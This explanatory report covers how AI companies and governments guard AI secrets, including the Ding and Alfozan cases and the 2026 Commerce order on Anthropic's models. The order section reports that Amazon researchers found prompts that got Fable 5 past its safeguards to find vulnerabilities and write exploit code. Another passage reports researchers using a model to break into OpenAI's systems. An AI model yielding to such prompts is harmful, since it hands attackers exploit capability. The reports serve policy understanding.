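A company that hires an engineer from a competitor gets whatever algorithmic insight she remembers, and in California her old employer can rarely stop her from taking the job. The old employer has no security clearance to withdraw, but it can limit what she sees while she still works there, enforce her contract, and sue if she misuses its secrets.

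### What an employer can enforce

AI companies normally require new staff to promise to keep confidential information secret, and the promise outlasts the job. If a former employee breaks it, the company can claim damages or ask a court to forbid further disclosure. Federal prosecutors can also bring charges for theft of trade secrets, which carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

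Employers in many places also use *non-compete clauses*, which bar departing employees from joining a competitor for a period, often six months or a year. California has had a law against them since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based there, so an engineer can leave one of them and start at another right away.

Trade secret law also leaves employees free to use their general skill and experience. An engineer who has spent three years training language models may use her sense of which experiments are worth running in any later job, but the exact mixture of data behind one model can be a trade secret. Much algorithmic insight falls between the two, and a court would have to decide how much of it belongs to the company.

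A company's secret is still a secret if a departing engineer memorized it instead of copying it, but misuse is then much harder to prove. Downloading a file leaves a record. An engineer who remembers that a method failed can save her new employer time by not trying it again, without leaving any record of why.

When an employee leaves for a similar job, her old employer might argue that she can't help using its secrets there, and ask a judge to block the move. California courts reject that argument. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets companies sue in federal court, also forbids judges to keep someone from taking a job merely because of what she knows. The company needs evidence that she threatens to misuse a secret, and it may get that evidence only after she has misused it.

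### Linwei Ding and Google's files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the indictment described in the US Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He allegedly evaded the software Google used to detect data leaving its network by copying text into the Notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

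The first indictment cited more than 500 files. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages describing Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years.

Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He spent five months in China from October 2022, meeting investors for part of that time, and then founded his own company there, all while working for Google. In December 2023 another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work. That month, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer, according to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic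 Espionage* (2026). Google apparently did not notice the uploads for about a year and a half.

A warhead designer would have had to report that travel and those business contacts. She could have lied about them, as Ding hid his from Google, but officials could then have suspended her clearance for lying, without proving theft.

Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not taken the reasonable steps to protect its secrets that trade secret law requires. More than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, and some carried no confidentiality notice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury still convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Apparently, a company can open a document to almost three times as many people as work in the whole US weapons complex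 and still persuade a jury that it is secret. That legal protection does not prevent employees from copying the document.

In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage convictions, ruling that prosecutors had not proved Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Prosecutors had pointed to his late 2023 application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure. But Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the judge as finding too little evidence of what he intended during that period. Some later news reports still say that he gave the material to China, though his lawyers said he never transferred it to anyone.

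On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The prison term was longer than the normal range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Sentences in similar cases have been of roughly similar length. Anthony Levandowski, who took files when he left Google's self-driving car project, received 18 months from a judge who called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen, the US Justice Department reported. An engineer who took secrets from the chip company Broadcom to a Chinese start-up received eight months. By comparison, Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni received five years for offering to help an undercover agent with nuclear weapons.

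Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors could try him because he was still living in California when the FBI arrested him. If he had moved to China before the indictment, he would probably have been as far out of reach as Abdul Qadeer Khan was in Pakistan.

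### xAI's suit against OpenAI

When an employee takes secrets to a competitor, the old employer may have a good case against the employee but almost none against the competitor. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information about its chatbot, Grok, when they left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026. She found no allegations that OpenAI had induced the employees to steal anything or that they had used stolen secrets in their new jobs, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*.

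Judge Lin let xAI try again with its trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI. xAI's central claim was that Xuechen Li, a senior engineer, had revealed confidential information while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the case permanently in June. According to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*, she held that asking a candidate about his previous work does not amount to inducing him to reveal trade secrets. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed any. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

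OpenAI called the lawsuit baseless and part of a campaign of harassment by Musk. The companies' rivalry is a good reason not to treat xAI's claims as evidence. The ruling matters for other companies too. Interviewers naturally ask what a candidate has built, and an honest answer may include a useful hint even if neither person intends theft. A stricter rule would make it risky to interview anyone with experience. Under the current rule, a company that loses a secret this way may be able to sue only the candidate, who is unlikely to be able to cover the loss.

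### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI said it used its own models to identify the employee who planted the device. On 9 October federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025, and OpenAI dismissed him.

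Prosecutors charged the former OpenAI engineer under a law against secretly recording conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. They have not charged him with spying or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, and the court has set his trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*.

Prosecutors broadened their claims in a November filing, saying they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". They also said he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. No jury has yet considered these claims. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer says he has no special or covert ties to its government,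 according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

Prosecutors may have chosen this charge simply because they could prove it quickly. To prove illegal recording, they don't have to identify a particular trade secret, show that OpenAI took reasonable steps to protect it, or establish that Alfozan meant to help a foreign state. Chhabria, who overturned Ding's espionage convictions, is also hearing this case. In early November he questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless the government produced evidence for a more serious charge.

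Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had at first refused Alfozan bail. The United States has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, and Tse told the court, "Once he leaves, there's no getting him back," according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that Alfozan was released in late November on a $1 million bond and that prosecutors promptly asked the court to revoke it.

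OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. If both that statement and the prosecutors' account are correct, the company's file controls worked, but its secrets still leaked through recorded speech. A recorder can also get around need-to-know rules by capturing a meeting that its owner had no right to attend.

### Compartmentalization at OpenAI

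OpenAI employees had warned about weak internal barriers for years, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV republished in late 2026. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems that year.

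Many of the complaints concerned a *monorepo*, a single store holding most of the company's code. Anyone with access to it could read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The table lists the reported problems alongside OpenAI's replies.

| Reported problem | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|
| The 2023 intruder took details of GPT-4 | The intruder reached only Slack chat channels that were open to the whole company |
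| Staff could read about many projects in the monorepo | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate, restricted stores, and the monorepo does not contain model weights |
| Research documents were widely available on GitHub and Slack | The company has restricted access to sensitive work |
| Nobody regularly reviewed the security of internal tools | The company now does so |
| In July 2026 researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the monorepo | The company thanked them and took steps to prevent similar attacks |

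OpenAI's replies to the complaints about research documents and internal tools each describe a change, which suggests that the complaints had some merit. Its reply about the monorepo is more of a defence. OpenAI says it has isolated the weights, which are the easiest secret to isolate. But the code can show how the company trains its models, so it may reveal much of the algorithmic insight that a competitor wants.

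OpenAI had tightened its rules by July 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Wilkins summarized in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. Under a practice it called "information tenting", the company reduced the number of employees who could see sensitive work, such as new algorithms, and limited where they could discuss it. The company also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked its computers from making outside connections without approval.

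The restrictions resemble wartime compartmentalization at Los Alamos, but without mail censors or a guarded perimeter. If Hacktron's account of its July 2026 break-in is right, they also did not close off OpenAI's monorepo. Hacktron sells security services and benefits from publicity, but OpenAI did not dispute that Hacktron's researchers had found a weakness.

The monorepo was so large and confusing that it may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Hacktron's researchers used a model made by Anthropic in the break-in. Reuters reported that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

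In late October a security start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said only that the data accessed included some business contact details and basic user account records. The two accounts differ on the most important point here, whether the hackers reached sensitive details of models, and Cathedral's chief executive did not answer Reuters's questions. In both this case and the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI, the reported target was staff chat, where researchers explain their ideas to one another in plain language. Those explanations may be more useful than the code to a thief seeking algorithmic insights.

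Companies also try to make staff more careful. OpenAI's training includes a story about a spy who brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The company tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners. The Straits Times' *Help wanted* reported that AI companies have also begun hiring former intelligence officers, most at salaries of $200,000 to $500,000. These experts can teach the methods of a weapons laboratory, but they can't search employees' homes or order them to stay in the country.

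### Publication as a business decision

A researcher at an AI company needs the employer's permission to publish, much as a warhead designer needs a classification reviewer's, but the criteria differ. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had tightened its review of papers and could delay strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Researchers told the newspaper that the laboratory was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad.

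Companies have become less open about their leading models in other ways too. Stanford HAI finds that developers no longer reveal the number of parameters, the size of the training data or the training time for several of the most resource-intensive models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ten years ago, a company would have struggled to recruit good researchers without letting them publish such details. High pay and access to scarce chips probably now make up for some of the recognition researchers lose by not publishing.

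Company review reduces the risk that one enthusiastic researcher will publish without anyone else's agreement. A manager who fears helping a competitor will also hold back many methods that could be dangerous. But protecting commercial secrets and preventing harm can conflict. A result about misuse may have little commercial value, so the company has no business reason to delay it. The company may also prefer to keep quiet about a safety problem that outsiders badly need to know about. Reviewers at a weapons laboratory are not trying to sell a product, though they have biases of their own, as the AEC's secrecy about human experiments showed.

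The review also covers only the company's own work. If a university group finds the same method, the company can't ask it to wait. AI companies decide separately what to withhold, with no shared reviewer like Gregory Breit's committee of 1940, and an agreement among competitors to withhold research might raise problems under competition law.

### What secrecy costs in speed and staff

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Security barriers slow work because an engineer who must ask for access to another team's code may wait days for an answer, or solve a problem that the other team has already solved. Moving a quarter of the production engineers to security also takes them away from products while OpenAI and Anthropic are both planning to sell shares to the public.

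OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open internal culture, partly to attract researchers, many of whom come from universities and expect to discuss their work. General Groves could make scientists accept strict rules because they were fighting a war and had few other places to do the research. An engineer who dislikes OpenAI's rules can leave for Meta, which reportedly offered some OpenAI staff nine-figure signing bonuses in 2025.

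A rough calculation suggests that limiting a secret to fewer employees makes it much less likely to leak. Suppose a training method stays valuable for a year, after which competitors will have found it themselves. At the rate of leaks that David Robert Grimes derived from the FBI forensic scandal, a method known to 2,000 employees would have a 32% chance of leaking within that year, compared with 2.4% if only 100 knew it. The true rate could easily be ten times higher or lower, but the reduction is large enough to justify considerable inconvenience for the few methods that matter most.

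Compartmentalization helps much less against job changes than against theft and accidental leaks. If a fifth of the staff leave each year, restricting a secret to 100 people instead of 2,000 cuts the number who leave with it from 400 to 20, but a competitor may need to hire only one of them. A company therefore also has to rely on pay, loyalty and the hope that its methods will be out of date by the time people leave, which it can make more likely by improving them. Weapons laboratories can't rely on their secrets going out of date, because a warhead design stays useful for decades.

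The balance between secrecy and speed is easier to judge for model weights. Few researchers need to copy the raw file, so restricting it barely slows their work, and the potential loss is enormous. Restricting discussion of training methods is much more disruptive, because many employees learn to do their jobs through it. A company that wants to avoid frustrating its staff needlessly should probably restrict weights first, then the details of its newest methods, and leave most other research open to employees.

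### Freedom to object

Employees of AI companies can criticize their employers far more freely than cleared weapons scientists can. AI companies lack the power the Army used to classify Szilard's 1945 petition. DePue criticized his former employer under his own name soon after leaving. In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a joint letter, about 16 times as many people as signed Szilard's petition.

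Companies have ways to discourage former employees from criticizing them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and its documents let it cancel their vested shares if they refused. For some, those shares were worth more than everything else they owned. The threat worked somewhat like the threat of losing a clearance, since the company could punish someone severely without going to court. But it depended on a contract, and OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists revealed them and embarrassed the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares.

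Criticizing a company's policy can sometimes reveal a trade secret. The people who told Reuters about the monorepo described a danger that the public and the government had an interest in knowing about, but they also told potential intruders where to look. Their disclosure is easier to defend because OpenAI's leaders had already heard similar warnings privately for years.

The law protects some of these disclosures. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an employee may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation of law. This protection is little help when a company is doing something dangerous but legal. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies even when the company has broken no law. It forbids developers of the most capable models from retaliating against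 employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

Neither law protects an employee who gives a secret method to a newspaper or posts it online because he thinks the world should have it. The California law also does not cover most engineers, since few of them have safety jobs. An engineer it does not cover who sees a serious but lawful danger has less protection for telling an official than a safety specialist has, and may decide that calling a reporter anonymously is safer.

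## The 2026 order on foreign staff and proposals to vet AI researchers

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, access its two newest models. US officials don't normally decide which employees of a private AI company may use its models. The department withdrew the order after 18 days, but it could send another company a similar letter. The episode added to a debate about whether leading AI researchers should need official approval, as weapons designers do.

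### A letter to one company

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a few partners who defend computer systems. Amazon researchers then found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials.

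On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company now needed an individual licence to send the models to any country or give access to any "'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, published in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

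US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a *deemed export*. If a company in California lets an Indian engineer read a controlled chip design, for example, that counts as an export to India. Defence contractors and chip makers have worked under this rule for decades.

The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence, instead of publishing a rule for everyone as it usually does. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. These are a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries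 such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person in the world, including citizens of close allies.

The department also treated use of a model as an export, although Anthropic's customers send requests over the internet and never receive the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

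On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the 2018 statute's notice process in issuing the order and whether other companies' models had the same ability, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). A customer with employees in Canada also sued, and the suit was still open when the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

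### Why Anthropic cut off everyone

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models that night for everyone, including Americans. Reddie notes that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, presumably because it made the disruption caused by the order obvious.

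The government needed only one letter to an American company to cut off, within hours, a product with hundreds of millions of users. It had much less power over what the company's staff knew. A foreign engineer who had helped train Fable 5 could no longer use the model but still remembered how to train it.

It is also doubtful that the order kept much ability from foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion, though it said that the Commerce Department's AI testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported the administration's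 view that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

### Exemption and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick allowed what he called "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Under the terms quoted by Axios, organizations on an attached list no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, and neither did their foreign employees or Anthropic's. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

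The exemption did not cover Fable 5, so for the next four days Anthropic's foreign engineers still needed a licence to use it, although they could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards. The government had also exempted these employees as a group, according to where they worked, and there is no sign that it considered them individually. This suggests that officials cared more about Fable's safeguards than about foreign staff, and that the order covered these employees mainly because export law applies to them automatically.

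The terms of the withdrawal support the same conclusion. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access for testing, faster warnings about misuse, joint research and work on a common industry standard. None of these published commitments concerned vetting its employees.

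Just Security cites a report in The Information that the administration had considered a broader rule barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, and that industry opposition kept it out of an executive order on AI signed on 2 June. According to Defense One (2026), that order explicitly prohibits a mandatory licensing system for new models. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to require licences for two new models.

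### Voluntary help with vetting

On 5 June, a week before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships may include intelligence about threats, joint tests of defences, better security for data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting".

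This help could be valuable because an employer can check a candidate's references but can't search intelligence files for her contacts with a foreign spy agency. Companies have tried to compensate by recruiting former officials. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA, The Straits Times reported. These former officials know how governments vet people, but they can't consult government files for a private employer.

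The memorandum's deadline for partnerships was 3 October 2026. Officials could meet it without vetting anyone, since vetting is an optional part of the partnerships. After the Anthropic order was withdrawn, Just Security still discussed government help with vetting as a possibility. Outsiders may find it hard to learn how far the work has gone since then, because the memorandum provides for a classified annex and a company has little reason to announce which of its employees the government is checking.

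A company might also hesitate to share details about its staff with a government that could become an opponent. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes this provision as aimed at companies that keep limiting how the government may use their technology.

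### Proposals for vetting AI staff

Just Security proposes that companies adapt the *technology control plans* that other firms use to manage deemed exports, which are written procedures specifying who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. Vetting would get stricter with access. Most staff would have their immigration status checked and be screened against government watch lists. Staff with more access would also face a review of their foreign ties. The few who could move raw model weights would go through something close to a security clearance, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting.

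The SL5 Task Force proposes a similar scale of vetting, monitoring and access controls in its security standard for AI. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from the research organization RAND for defences meant to withstand the most capable states.

Just Security also recommends that AI companies log what employees ask internal models and what the models produce. A chip company can record who opened a drawing, but an AI model can produce sensitive information that was never in a file. Such logs might catch a thief who uses a model to learn about a subject outside his job, though they would not capture conversations between colleagues.

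Others want protection closer to that of a weapons programme. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about Chinese infiltration, called publicly in 2024 for security that only a state could provide. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argued that the government should treat leading AI companies as strategic national assets. He thought Chinese intelligence was very likely targeting them and warned that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve in months. Arnold has written at length about the harm that government secrecy does, so he is an unlikely advocate of more secrecy. Supporters of light regulation reply that companies already have good reasons to prevent theft.

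His point about timing supports starting early on buildings and supply chains, which take a long time to put in place. It is a weaker argument for clearing everyone now, since a government could vet a small group within months if it had to.

A government-led project would go further. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). If such a project became the only lawful place to do this research, officials would have the same power over AI engineers that they have over warhead designers. But the government would first have to persuade researchers to join, and would probably have to exclude many foreign staff or change the citizenship rule for clearances. It would also have to close or absorb several competing companies, and it would still have no authority over laboratories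 in China.

### How many people would need vetting?

AI companies don't publish their access lists, so any estimate of how many people would need vetting rests on assumptions. Suppose the rules cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. If each of the five lets 200 people move raw weights, the government would have to vet 1,000 people. Many more know important methods, including the OpenAI staff who could read about other teams' projects in the company's shared code. If each company has 5,000 such people, the total is 25,000. The widest possible group is everyone Stanford HAI counts as an AI author or inventor in the United States.

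The table also assumes that a fifth of each group leaves every year, that each replacement waits 205 days (the government's recent figure for a first Top Secret clearance), and that officials refuse 2% of people.

| Who needs vetting | People | New staff waiting at any time | Refusals in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who can move weights | 1,000 | 110 | 20 |
| Staff who know key methods | 25,000 | 2,800 | 500 |
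| All US AI authors and inventors | 220,520 | 24,800 | 4,400 |

The waiting figures are probably too high, because people who move between these companies could keep their approval. The refusal figures may be too low, because the 2% rate comes from defence work, where most applicants are citizens who expect to pass, while about two-thirds of leading AI researchers in the United States come from abroad.

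Even if the company numbers are wrong by a factor of two, the government could handle the volume. A group of 25,000 is less than half the weapons complex's workforce and about 0.5% of the people eligible for access to classified information. The government would find it much harder to deal with the 500 people it refused. They would already know the methods, and would have a grievance and a reason to look for work elsewhere, possibly abroad. The Dutch authorities had the same problem in 1975, when they moved Abdul Qadeer Khan off centrifuge work he already understood.

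Vetting only the people who can move weights avoids most of this trouble, but it would probably have missed Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan, since neither is known to have taken weights. A single check at hiring might also have missed Ding, whose known contacts with a start-up began three years after he joined Google. Continuous vetting would have been more likely to reveal his months in China.

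### Objections to vetting

Strict rules could drive away the people who give American companies their lead. China recruits foreign researchers through state programmes, and Just Security warns that engineers will go elsewhere if they expect an American employer to restrict their work. AI companies in London or Paris could also hire them. The risk is greatest under a rule based on nationality alone, because a researcher can do nothing to satisfy it.

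Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with permanent residence, according to Mint, and export rules don't normally count permanent residents as foreign persons. If Lutnick used the term in its usual sense, an order like his would have covered a Canadian on a work visa but not Alfozan. Mint also reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, used Alfozan's arrest to warn about foreign nationals at AI companies in general.

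Screening staff by conduct is fairer than screening them by nationality. One set of arms export rules does not bar foreign employees for their nationality alone, and some employers can instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or business ties. But this screening could also flag an honest immigrant who visits her parents in China every year. Suppose one in 1,000 of the 25,000 people who know key methods would steal them, which is close to the rate of spying at wartime Los Alamos. If a check flags 80% of the thieves and 5% of everyone else, it flags 20 thieves and about 1,250 innocent people. Treating a flag as proof would repeat the mistake investigators made with Wen Ho Lee on a much larger scale.

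In California, an employer that orders a background report on a job candidate from an outside firm must tell her what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and let her request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to its subject.

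Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Congress could also override the state rules for a narrow set of jobs. Either change would make vetting easier, but it could leave an engineer without work and unable to find out why. Unlike a weapons designer, she might have no right to request a hearing, so a vetting scheme would need to include a way to appeal from the start.

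Delay does more harm in AI than in weapons work. If a training method stays valuable for a year, a new employee who waits 205 days misses more than half of that time. Deemed-export licences add another wait. Each application covers one foreign person, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. The rules exempt some technology for citizens of partner countries, but Chinese citizens have no comparable exemption. If the technology falls under the stricter arms rules, the policy is to refuse them a licence. Just Security proposes limiting the damage by keeping such employees out of a few tasks, such as certain weapons-related tests, and letting them work on the rest.

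Gibbons argues more generally that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray. She accepts that the comparison usefully shows the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But she quotes two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose capability. Vetting employees to prevent theft would not stop a chief executive from deciding to publish a model.

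Her criticism is stronger against a new Manhattan Project than against graduated vetting, which Just Security bases largely on the experience of chip makers and defence contractors. Those firms also sell products, compete for staff and employ foreigners, and they have restricted sensitive work without excluding everyone born abroad. However, they usually know in advance which drawings are sensitive.

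### China's limits on travel

China instead controls whether some AI staff may leave the country. It has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state firms. In 2026 it extended this to private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report from May carried by The Straits Times. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission. Now some founders, researchers and executives must get approval before any trip abroad. Officials choose them for their importance to the country, whatever their rank or employer.

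The limits then widened. On 15 September China announced exit bans for people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), which summarizes that report, adds that officials plan to lengthen the list. An executive presumably has a stronger reason to return if his family must stay behind.

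Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources for its report of the rules on AI staff, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people they cover. If the reports are right, China has a power over ordinary engineers that the United States lacks. Russia kept a similar power over weapons scientists after 1991, but it applied to people who had seen state secrets, while the Chinese list can include someone who has only ever worked for a private start-up.

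Travel limits make it harder for a foreign company to hire a whole team. They don't stop a researcher from explaining a method by email or to a visitor in Beijing, and they don't apply to the model weights that Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. They may also prompt ambitious engineers to emigrate before becoming important enough to go on the list.

Chinese researchers who already work abroad must instead decide whether to go back. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, joked that moves back to China might now be "one way journeys", according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. China's travel limits therefore give a Chinese engineer in California a new reason to stay, while an American rule that barred her from the best models would give her a reason to leave.
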